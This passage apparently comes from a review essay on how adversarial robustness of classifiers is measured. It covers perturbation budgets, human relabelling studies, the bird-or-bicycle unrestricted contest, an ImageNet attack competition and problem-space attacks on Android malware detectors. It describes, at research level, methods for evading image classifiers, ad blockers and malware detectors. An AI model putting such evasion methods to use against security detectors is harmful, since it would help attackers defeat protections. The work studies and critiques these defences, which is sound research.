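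- f(x*) = f(x), so the model's answer is unchanged
- O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥, so people now see a different digit
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change is within the budget

In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. A model that outputs "3" both times is right before the change and wrong after it. Without the limit on distance, an attacker who starts from an 8 could submit any ordinary digit that the model misclassifies as an 8.

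The usual measure of robust accuracy compares every answer with the original label, so it counts the model's "3" as correct. The same measure had the opposite fault in the trivial attack on overlapping classes, where it counted a detector's correct "9" as an error.

The size of the smallest class-changing perturbation is

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

where y is the original label. Suppose ε*(x) is 0.35 for a particular 3. With a budget of 0.3, a model that always answers "3" is right about every variant that people can read. With a budget of 0.4, the permitted variants include at least one image that people read as another digit, and a model gets full marks only by calling that one a 3 too. Nobody can calculate ε*(x), because it depends on human judgement, but each altered image that people relabel gives an upper bound on it.

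### How the images were made and what people saw

The program takes training digits from classes other than the test digit's and slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them, which should not change the digit they show. It then looks for the version closest to the test digit. For the ℓ∞ attack, it chooses a suitable target, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves every pixel towards that target as far as the budget allows. With a budget of 0.4, a pixel that is 0.1 in the original and 0.9 in the target ends up at 0.5.

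The ℓ0 attack must change as few pixels as possible. The program groups the pixels that differ substantially into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and uses a generative network to find which result looks most like the new digit. This halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people gave the image the same label and that label differed from the original.

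| Images | Budget | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | none | 0% |
| ℓ0, by program | about 26 pixels | 55% |
| ℓ∞, by program | 0.3 | 21% |
| ℓ∞, by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| ℓ∞, by program | 0.4 | 37% |
| ℓ∞, by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so careless labelling can't explain the results. The 70% rule also favours the defender. If half the people see a 3 and half see a 5, the attack counts as a failure, although a change within the budget has clearly not preserved the label.

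At 0.4, the program relabelled far fewer digits than the researcher did by hand (37% against 88%), so its figure reflects the program's limits more than how many digits can change within that budget. The 88% is also rough, because it comes from only 50 images altered by one person.

On the program's 100 images at 0.4, the certified classifier gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with people on 63%, which is about what one would expect from any classifier whose answer stays constant throughout the budget, since people changed their answer on 37%. Likewise, it agreed with people on 12% of the handmade images, and people changed their answer on 88%. These agreement rates therefore mostly measure how often people changed their answers.

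The proof is correct. It guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same, but the claim of 87% robust accuracy also assumes that the true label does. If the 50 handmade digits are typical, an attacker can get people to relabel 88% of digits. Since the classifier provably keeps its answer on 87%, at least 75% of digits would fall in both groups. Each of those has a permitted variant that the classifier gets wrong, so its worst-case accuracy against human labels would be at most about 25%.

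### Why robust models ignore faint strokes

Every robust model that Tramèr and colleagues tested did worse than an undefended one on the images that people had relabelled. At a budget of 0.3, the undefended model agreed with people on 33% of these images. A model adversarially trained for that budget agreed on none, although it had 92% robust accuracy by the usual measure. Models trained for larger budgets did worse than those trained for smaller ones, and even training for 0.1 lowered agreement somewhat.

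The harm also extended to perturbations larger than those used in training. A model trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it was more likely than an undefended model to miss a real change of digit at that distance.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, shows how this can happen with a simple example. A classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. A black pixel raised to 0.4 still rounds to black, and a white one lowered to 0.6 still rounds to white, so an attacker with a budget of 0.4 achieves almost nothing. But a person can easily see a stroke at 0.4. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding.

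The test set doesn't reveal this weakness because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost entirely black and white, so faint strokes are rare. Models can also rely on features that predict the label only in such tidy data. For example, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a fairly good indication of whether the digit is an 8, and small changes in brightness hardly affect this count, but it has very little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

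Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial problem. One feature is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. A second feature is +1 or −1. Its sign nearly always matches the first feature's in the cleaned-up dataset, but only slightly more often than chance outside it. A classifier that uses only the second feature is almost perfect on the dataset and withstands any change of up to 0.99. But an attacker can flip the sign of the first feature, and therefore the true label, with a change of just over 0.5, and the classifier's output will stay the same.

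Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits makes such shortcuts less useful, and it brought the robust models' labels closer to the ones people gave. The models trained for large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended model.

### Looking for a better distance

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance to replace ℓ∞ that perfectly matches human judgement is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. They define a perfect match as a distance for which x is closer to x₁ than to x₂ whenever x and x₁ have the same true label and x₂ has a different one.

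Someone who had the distance could build a perfect classifier by picking one example of each digit, measuring how far a new image is from each of the ten, and returning the label of the nearest. This works because, by definition, the example with the right label is always nearest. Conversely, someone who had a perfect classifier could set the distance to 0 between images with the same label and to 1 between images with different labels, which satisfies the definition.

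Ordinary distances such as ℓ2 do not reliably separate changes to the true label from changes that people cannot see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size is invisible, so any ℓ2 budget large enough to include the noise also includes the pineapple.

The theorem doesn't rule out imperfect distances that are still useful. A threat model requires only that images within ε of the test images keep their labels. A small enough ε usually ensures that, even if some goldfinch images are closer to a pineapple image than to other goldfinch images. But a small ε also excludes most of the changes that a model ought to withstand.

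If the distance is imperfect near x, there may be an image farther from x than ε*(x) that still has the original label. A model robust up to some ε below ε*(x) may misclassify that image. Raising ε to cover it also brings in an image with a different label, which a model robust at the larger ε would misclassify, so no single budget avoids both errors.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) proposed measuring distance in the space of features that people use for the task, where the background of a handwritten 0 would not matter. Nobody has access to that space, so researchers approximate it with a neural network. The definition separately requires that the true label stay the same.

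The best-known approximation is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares how the inner layers of a network respond to two images. Its developers fitted it to people's judgements of similarity. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) needed a distance that separates changes that keep the human label from changes that flip it. LPIPS separated them when it used an adversarially trained network, but not when it used the standard one.

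That is encouraging, but the evidence is indirect. Having people label images during training would have been too expensive, so Addepalli and colleagues assumed that certain attacks produce one kind of change and other attacks produce the other. They used the distance to train a CIFAR-10 classifier at a budget of 16/255, where both kinds occur. In one of their images, an attack has made a frog look partly like a deer. Ordinary adversarial training still trains the classifier to label such an image "frog". Raising the budget for ordinary adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 cut accuracy on unaltered images from 81% to 65%.

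### Noticing a change and changing a label

Many papers justify a perturbation budget by saying that people can't see the change. This can mean that people can't tell the altered image from the original, or that the altered image looks natural on its own, and neither is the same as keeping its label. An image that nobody can distinguish from a natural original also looks natural and keeps its label. But an image that looks natural or keeps its label may still be easy to distinguish from the original, and it may have only one of those two properties. For example, a photograph of a different animal looks natural but has a different label, and a 4 with a grey smudge keeps its label but looks tampered with.

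*IAP* (2025) tested whether people could spot its attack, which alters only a small patch of an image. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning saw pairs of clean and attacked images and picked out the attacked one 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for another patch attack. They could also answer that both images looked clean, so the 4.2% shows that they rarely noticed the change. Forcing them to choose one image would better test whether they could notice it.

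Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds one at a time and asked whether each had been altered. They missed most changes of 1/255 but spotted more than 80% of those of 8/255. They had seen examples beforehand and knew what to look for, so someone glancing at an image might miss more. The photographs were also 224 pixels wide, while CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide. Addepalli and colleagues treat 8/255 as imperceptible on CIFAR-10.

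Redgrave and Czajka suggest that changes of 8/255 may be too obvious to count as successful attacks. That follows only if somebody looks at the images and the attacker has to avoid suspicion. Whether real attackers face those conditions is a separate question. Visible noise in a photo of a bird doesn't change the bird's species, so a classifier that names another species has made a mistake.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of attacks with no limit on pixel changes, such as recolouring parts of a photograph or redrawing it with a generative model. In the study, 346 people rated real and attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each person saw 50 real and 50 attacked images, usually without seeing the originals of the attacked ones.

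Earlier studies had often been too small for firm conclusions. If a study finds no significant difference between real and attacked images, the attack may be invisible, or the study may have had too few participants. A careless study could therefore make a visible attack seem invisible. To avoid this, Fazlija and colleagues passed an attack only if the average rating of its images was demonstrably within 0.2 of that of real images. None of the six attacks they tested passed.

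Their definition of a successful attack requires that the image keep its label and look unmodified, but the participants rated only how it looked. The result refutes the idea that these attacks are imperceptible. It doesn't show whether people would still have named the same object.

*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) used human annotators to check whether attacked images kept their true label, a test that doesn't require the change to be invisible. Its attack works through an element of the picture called the carrier and is meant to leave the main subject recognisable. Three annotators labelled each of 5,400 attacked images without knowing which attack had produced it or what the model had answered. They chose from four options, including the attacker's target label, and picked the real subject more than 99.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the true label didn't change, although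 two of the other options were only distractors and the question asked specifically for the primary subject.

### The gap between classes in CIFAR-10

A defender can reply that MNIST at 0.4 is an extreme case. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is still the most common choice for CIFAR-10. That budget is small compared with the distance between classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched for the closest pairs of images with different labels.

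| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |

They prove that such a gap makes a perfectly robust classifier possible. A CIFAR-10 image that an attacker moves by 0.031 is still at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every image of another class. A classifier with access to the whole dataset could return the class of the nearest image and always be right. The guarantee holds for any budget below half the gap.

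Separation therefore rules out the trivial attack at 8/255, so overlap between dataset images can't explain a classifier's failure at that perturbation size. Yang and colleagues note that closer pairs may exist outside the datasets, and the measured gap does depend on sample size. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives a gap of 0.27 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the larger training set contains a closer pair.

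But separation is weak evidence of how people will label the perturbed images. On MNIST, half of the smaller gap is about 0.37, so at a budget of 0.3 the nearest-image classifier gets every perturbed image right by the dataset's labels. At that budget, people relabelled 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones, and the classifier would get all of those relabelled images wrong by people's labels.

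MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so a single pixel at the edge of a stroke can put two of them far apart in ℓ∞ distance. The gap of 0.737 means that any two training digits with different labels differ by at least that much in at least one pixel. It doesn't mean that the images between them are unreadable or that they keep either label.

Perturbations can also change the true label on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes of 25/255 (0.098), less than half of 0.212, reliably misled people. Addepalli and colleagues consider 32/255 useless as a budget because changes of that size often change the label people assign.

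### People and the hardest images at 8/255

The most direct evidence about 8/255 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time, and collected the 2,629 attacked test images it got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label them.

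The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, and GPT-4 scored 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at about 90%, assuming that people would have recognised all 7,371 images that the classifier got right. They project that, as computing and data increase, robust accuracy will level off at about the same figure.

An attacked image counted as valid if two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, about 280 images, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the classifier, so ε*(x) seems to be at most 8/255 for those images. Most of the rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

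Three people from the research team are a very small sample, and some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise before the attack. But the attack was designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who tried to change what people see might well succeed on some of the other 7,371 images, so the share of vulnerable images could be higher than 7%.

Excluding the invalid images raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. A difference of about six points matters when comparing the best models, but a defence whose accuracy falls to almost zero under an adaptive attack would still be weak with six more points. Attacks on weak models probably also produce fewer invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

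Removing invalid images is one way to repair the measure. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) builds the same idea into its definition of an adversarial change, which excludes any change that alters the true label. A model is then no longer penalised for correctly answering "deer" after an attack has turned a frog into a deer. But it isn't penalised for still answering "frog" either, which is the same kind of mistake the certified digit classifier made. To catch that mistake, a tester has to keep the image and ask people for its new label.

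### Agreement with people beyond the budget

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared people with four ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. They searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that one classifier confidently labelled as, say, a lion and another as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures, and ten people judged each one.

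The classifiers matched an individual's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority vote of the other participants matched that choice at least 85% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers did no better.

The four classifiers' average of about 50% follows from the design. The two classifiers that produced a picture always disagree about it, so when one matches a person's judgment, the other doesn't. A single classifier could still have scored much higher at the others' expense, but none of the four did. A simulated classifier that judged as people do reached about 86%.

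The results for 17 other robust classifiers don't have this limitation, because those classifiers played no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between two people.

Reznik and colleagues point out that none of this counts against a claim of robustness at 4/255, because the pictures aren't small changes to natural photographs. But among the 17 classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy showed no clear tendency to agree more with people, so a better score within the budget is little reason to expect a classifier to do better outside it.

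## The bird-or-bicycle contest and attacks without a limit on change

A budget of 8/255 leaves most CIFAR-10 labels intact, but few real attackers have a reason to stay within it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) surveyed well over fifty papers that used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it by at most ε. Many of these papers claimed to improve security, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real attacker in that position.

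### Five kinds of attacker freedom

They sort attackers by whether they can choose the input they start from and by what the finished input must preserve.

| Kind of attack | Starting input | What the result must satisfy | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Given | Nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Given | It still shows the same thing | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
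| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It seems real to a person | A voicemail that makes a voice assistant unlock a door |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a required message or function | Spam |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

The pirate streaming a boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the original broadcast. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they accept a picture that is cropped or filmed off a television screen. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so there is no original for the messages to resemble. Malware belongs in the same row of the table, but the program has to keep working and nobody needs to look at it.

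The attacker needs the voicemail to sound innocent only if somebody is listening and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. Otherwise, the attacker can play any noise that triggers the command. The defender can change the device instead of the classifier, for example by making the device announce every command it receives.

### The stop sign

The most common justification for small budgets was that an attacker could slightly alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it and crashes. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down fools every classifier, in any light and from any angle, and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind sometimes knocks signs down too, so a self-driving car must cope with missing stop signs anyway. A classifier that resists invisible changes but misreads ordinary signs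 more often may make the car less safe.

Other examples in the literature had similar problems. A driver might subtly alter a number plate to fool a traffic camera, but a person can review the photograph. A spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs defeats both the camera and the reviewer.

A subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer and is easier to deny. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can make a visible one, or start from a different input. Most attackers therefore prefer invisibility but don't need it, and a threat model that requires it leaves out the attacks they would fall back on.

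*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) offered a counterexample. Some ad blockers scan the web page as it appears on screen and hide whatever looks like an advertisement. An ad network has to get a particular client's ad past the blocker, so it can't keep trying new ads until one gets through. The network can study the classifier for as long as it likes, because the software runs in the user's browser. It also doesn't want to spoil the page for the user. Tramèr and colleagues fooled all seven visual detectors they tested, with a success rate of 100%. In one attack, a Facebook user posts an image that causes the blocker to hide somebody else's post.

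This is a real case of an attacker with a fixed starting point and a strong reason to change little, but it gives weaker support for requiring that the change be imperceptible. The user never sees the original ad, so the altered one only has to look like a normal ad, and an ad network would probably accept a faint visible pattern if nothing subtler worked.

### The case for keeping a budget

Carlini and colleagues still consider ℓp limits worth keeping as a minimum test. The limits are precise, so anyone can check whether an attack stayed within them without asking people to look at the images. They add that, even without a real attacker, studying robustness can help estimate how badly a system could fail through bad luck and measure how far machines still are from human perception. They share the doubts about the stop sign, since few people could make money by crashing self-driving cars.

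Ian Goodfellow, who worked on both papers, had helped introduce ℓp limits as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that the solutions had not carried over. They tested an adversarially trained MNIST classifier that nobody had broken at its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. When they changed only background pixels more than two steps from any bright stroke, the digits stayed perfectly readable, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a single line across the digit at a random angle also caused a misclassification, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model.

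Neither attack refutes the classifier's robustness claim, because both exceed the budget. But they show that passing a test within the budget is little evidence of robustness against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable. A classifier that fails within the budget will usually also fail against attackers with more freedom, but not always. For example, someone holding a mask up to a phone can't set the camera's pixels one by one.

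Limits on how much an attacker may change an input also draw attention away from the simplest attack, which is to submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog, fooled it with a granola bar and a traffic cone. Many defences raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

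Goodfellow disagrees with part of this argument in the paper. He argues that an attacker can exploit a rare error if it is easy to find and repeat, so the error rate on ordinary images isn't a good measure of security either. He suggests weighting accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison, a defended model that was less accurate on ordinary images was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

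### A contest with no budget

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a threat model in which the attacker generates an image from scratch and is not limited to small changes. Four months later, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest that also set no limit on change. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get its code and trained weights, and could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) gives photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models as examples.

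Brown and colleagues argue for dropping the budget partly because it covers so few images. They estimate that the images within 16/255 of any ImageNet test photograph make up at most one in 10^4494 of all possible images. (Their own formula gives about one in 10^47,354.) The estimate proves little either way, because almost all possible images are noise that nobody would call a bird.

In earlier threat models, an image close to a labelled original was assumed to share its label. The contest had no originals, so people had to supply the label. At least three paid judges would look at each submitted image and say whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. To answer "definitely", a judge had to be confident that no other judge would guess the opposite. An image was valid only if all the judges answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The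 object also had to be real, fill at least half the picture, and have no part hidden or cut off. Toys, paintings and cartoons didn't count, but photorealistic renderings did.

These rules exclude images of a bird riding a bicycle, aerial views of a park and random noise. A defender who thought the judges had passed an ambiguous image could appeal to a review board, which would ask more judges or decide for itself. Attackers could appeal only in exceptional cases, since they could usually submit a similar image instead. The organisers planned to publish every judge's answers, and to re-examine all rejected images before awarding the main prize.

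Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can tell them apart in almost any picture and existing models could label ordinary test images perfectly, but nobody could solve the task with hand-written rules. A successful attack would therefore be hard to blame on the task.

### Why one confident error loses

With O(x′) for the label that the judges agree on, a defence loses if this quantity is 1:

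max over x′ with O(x′) ∈ {bird, bicycle} of 1{ f(x′) ∉ {O(x′), abstain} }

Ordinary robust risk averages a maximum like this over many starting images, each with its own small neighbourhood. Without a budget, every starting image has the same neighbourhood, the set of all valid images, so the maximum is the same for each and averaging changes nothing. One valid image that a model confidently misclassifies is therefore enough to refute the claim that it makes no confident mistakes. This strictness also suits the organisers' aim of a system that could be trusted whenever it was confident, as a car's vision system should be when it classifies the road as clear of people.

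Abstaining on an attacker's image never counted as an error. To stop a model from abstaining on everything, the organisers required it to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly, so it could abstain on at most 20% of them.

This leaves a loophole, because a model could recognise images that closely resemble the organisers' own collection and abstain on all others. Such a model might win and still be useless on new photographs, just as a classifier that rejects every smudged road sign is of little use to a car. Keeping the collection private makes this harder, and the organisers reserved the right to run further tests. But a defender can legitimately abstain when an image looks manipulated, and the rules set no numerical threshold for distinguishing that from excessive caution.

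Half the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days after the review board put a small bounty on it, and the other half was for attackers. Each new defence also had to withstand every attack image already submitted. The organisers limited each team to ten images a day because people had to check them. The limit would have hindered attackers little, since they had the model and could test their images on it before submitting any. Three months of failed attempts by outsiders competing for money would have been much better evidence of robustness than a developer's own tests.

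### The warm-up, and a contest that never started

Before offering prizes, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: rotations and shifts, an ℓ∞ attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and an ℓ2 attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original. The leaderboard on the *unrestricted adversarial examples* GitHub page gives each model's accuracy on the 80% of images it was most confident about. All three models below scored 100% on unaltered images.

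| Model | Rotations and shifts | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network trained on ImageNet | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score here is weak evidence of robustness, because none of the attacks adapted to the defence. Brown and colleagues had demonstrated this problem themselves with a few lines of code that added random noise to each image and replaced the model's probabilities with zeros and ones. This stopped both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 attack without making the model more robust. The noise kept moving the boundary that the ℓ2 attack follows, and the rounded outputs had no slope for the ℓ∞ attack to estimate. Qin and Uesato's entry relied on adversarial training, which has a better record, but only the main contest could have tested it properly.

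In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking Qin and Uesato's result and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded in October 2024 that the project's code was last changed on 17 September 2020, and a December 2025 record on Good First Issue gives the same date. The full contest appears never to have started, which would mean that no defence faced the 90-day test.

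### Large changes allowed: the 2021 ImageNet competition

A later competition did reach human judging. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes how about a hundred teams attacked image classifiers on a platform run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Only attackers competed. They didn't know which models they would face, and the models could not abstain. Each team received ImageNet photographs and could alter them as visibly as it liked, as long as a person would still recognise the same object.

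In the final round, each team's program altered 5,000 new photographs. Five people compared each successful image with its original. They voted on whether the subject had changed and rated the image quality on a five-level scale. The score was

Σ over images that fooled the model of S × Q/5

where S is 1 if the majority found the subject unchanged and 0 otherwise, and Q is the average quality rating. An image that fooled the model, kept its subject and had an average rating of 3 earned 0.6 points. The maximum total was 5,000, and the winning team scored 2,210.

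The published figures for three of the top five teams are enough to compare success rates with people's ratings. Advers and fangzheng00 reported their success rates and total scores, which give the average quality of their images. AdvRandom reported its total score and average quality, which give its success rate. An image whose subject had changed counts as zero in the average.

| Team (place) | Largest ℓ∞ change it allowed | Success rate | Average quality, out of 5 | Score |
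|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom (1st) | 64/255, but as little as possible | 78% | 2.85 | 2,210 |
| Advers (4th) | 32/255 | 95% | 1.90 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 (5th) | 16/255 | 78% | 2.30 | 1,805 |

Advers fooled the models far more often than the winner but lost because its images looked worse. AdvRandom tried increasingly large budgets on each photograph and stopped at the first that seemed sufficient.

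All three teams had given themselves an ℓ∞ budget, which the rules didn't require but the scoring encouraged. In the earlier rounds, a program multiplied each team's success rate by measures of how natural its images looked and how close they stayed to the originals. Advers had tried several kinds of attack and settled on small pixel changes because they scored better. The organisers had included closeness to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures found online, which the bird-or-bicycle rules would have allowed.

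The competition therefore tested changes that preserved the images' content, with extra credit for subtlety, so its results provide little evidence of what attackers would do with complete freedom. They are also weak evidence against any serious defence, because the target models had little protection beyond padding and blurring the images.

### What human judges cost

In their study of whether people notice attacks, Fazlija and colleagues recommend paying participants £9 an hour for an 18-minute session of 106 images, or about 2.5 pence per judgement. At that rate, three judgements would cost less than eight pence, although the bird-or-bicycle questionnaire would take longer because judges must also outline the object.

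Finding reliable judges is harder. Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people to their first experiment but could use the ratings of only 74. Seventeen failed a colour-vision test, even though the recruitment service had screened out people who reported being colour-blind. Another 16 failed a test of whether they understood the task, and five didn't pay enough attention.

People are also too slow to take part in the search. An iterative attack may try thousands of versions of an image, too many for three judges to review. The attacker must use a substitute for human judgement during the search and learns only at the end whether the image is valid. Fazlija and colleagues tried the language model GPT-4o as a preliminary judge, and it consistently flagged the altered images for four of their six attacks. Using a model as the judge could also make the test circular, because the judge may share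 the weaknesses of the models under test.

### Where the judges' verdict fails

Requiring the judges to be unanimous favours the defender. Suppose each judge, independently, has a 90% chance of being certain about an unusual photograph of a bird. All three judges will be certain 73% of the time. On a panel of five, all will be certain only 59% of the time, but a majority will be certain 99% of the time. Unanimity protects a defence from losing to a bad image, but it also means that mistakes on unusual but legitimate images often don't count, and those images are where an attacker is most likely to find mistakes.

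Whether an attack counts as valid also depends on what annotators are shown and asked. The 2021 annotators saw the original image beside the altered one, which may have helped them recognise objects they would have missed in the altered image alone. Fazlija and colleagues asked whether an image looked modified, and all six attacks they tested failed by that standard. Any of the six could still have produced a winning image in the bird-or-bicycle contest, where an obviously edited bicycle was valid as long as it was clearly a bicycle.

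Adversarial images can also fool the human judges. Gilmer and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both cite an experiment in which people who saw such images only briefly misread some of them. If hurried judges all make the same mistake, the defender loses even though the classifier was correct, and can only appeal.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a model without confident mistakes may be possible only for unambiguous tasks. Telling birds from bicycles is such a task because hardly anything lies between them. But a handwritten 4 can look much like a 9, and there is no clear line between an unwanted advertisement and a newsletter that some recipients like. If half the judges call a spammer's message spam, a rule requiring them to be unanimous would make it an invalid attack even if it reached the inbox. Testing a spam filter only on messages that everyone agrees on would leave out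 much of what spammers could exploit.

For some detectors, looking at the input doesn't settle the label, so even a unanimous panel could be wrong. Whether a program is malicious depends on what it does when it runs, and whether a person wrote an essay depends on how it came to be written.

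## Malware and intrusion detectors, where the attack must still work

A limit on the size of a change does not suit malware, because a program can break after a tiny change or still do damage after a complete rewrite. So the natural test of validity is to run the altered program and observe what it does.

### Features and programs

Most malware detectors judge a program from a list of numbers called features, which software extracts from it, such as the size of the file or whether the program asks to send text messages. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains these lists, from the problem space, which contains the programs. An attacker can set an image's pixel values directly, but a list of features may fit many programs or none, and there is usually no procedure for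 turning the list back into a program.

A hypothetical detector for phone apps adds 2 points if an app requests permission to send texts, adds 1 if the app contains the command that sends them, and subtracts 1 if the app has a help page. It flags every app that scores above 1.5. A malicious app that secretly texts expensive numbers has the first two features and scores 3. The easiest attack in feature space is to switch off the first feature, which lowers the score to 1. But the phone blocks texts from an app that lacks the permission, so no app with those features can send the texts, and the detector is correct not to flag them.

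Adding a help page would lower the score only to 2. In a real app the page might also need permission to go online, and if the detector adds half a point for that, the score is 2.5. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. If z is the program, T the attacker's changes and φ the step that extracts the features, then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where x is the original list of features, δ the change the attacker wanted and η the side effects. An attack succeeds if the detector accepts this list and the altered program meets four constraints:

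- Available transformations: the attacker makes only changes that are within their power. Some attackers can add to a program but not remove anything.
- Preserved semantics: the program still behaves as it must. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests that both versions have to pass.
- Plausibility: the program looks genuine to an analyst who inspects it by hand.
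- Robustness to preprocessing: the changes survive whatever happens to the input before the detector sees it, such as the removal of unused code.

The last constraint is easy to overlook. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that altered network traffic lost some of its effect when the researchers saved it to a file and read it back in.

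Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the program can exist only if there is an attack on its features, provided the permitted feature changes include every change a valid program could produce. The converse requires that the attacker can make every permitted feature change exactly, without side effects. Someone editing an image can do that, but a malware author generally can't. A proof that no permitted feature change fools a detector therefore also covers real programs, but a successful attack on the features doesn't show that any working program would evade the detector.

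*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) concludes that success rates measured in feature space systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve. Some researchers now word their claims accordingly. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri (2026) altered the features of network connections and reported the result as a "model-space vulnerability", without claiming that an attacker could generate such traffic.

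### An experiment on 170,000 Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, 17,625 of them malicious, to test whether an attack could meet all four constraints. They trained two detectors on two thirds of the apps and kept the rest for testing. DREBIN adds up weights for the features it finds in an app, such as permissions and web addresses. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. The attacker knew everything about both detectors and could add material to an app but not remove any.

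The attacks were tested only on malicious apps that the detector had caught, which were 5,330 of 5,952 for DREBIN and 4,108 for Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, therefore missed 31% of the malware before it was altered, compared with 10% for DREBIN.

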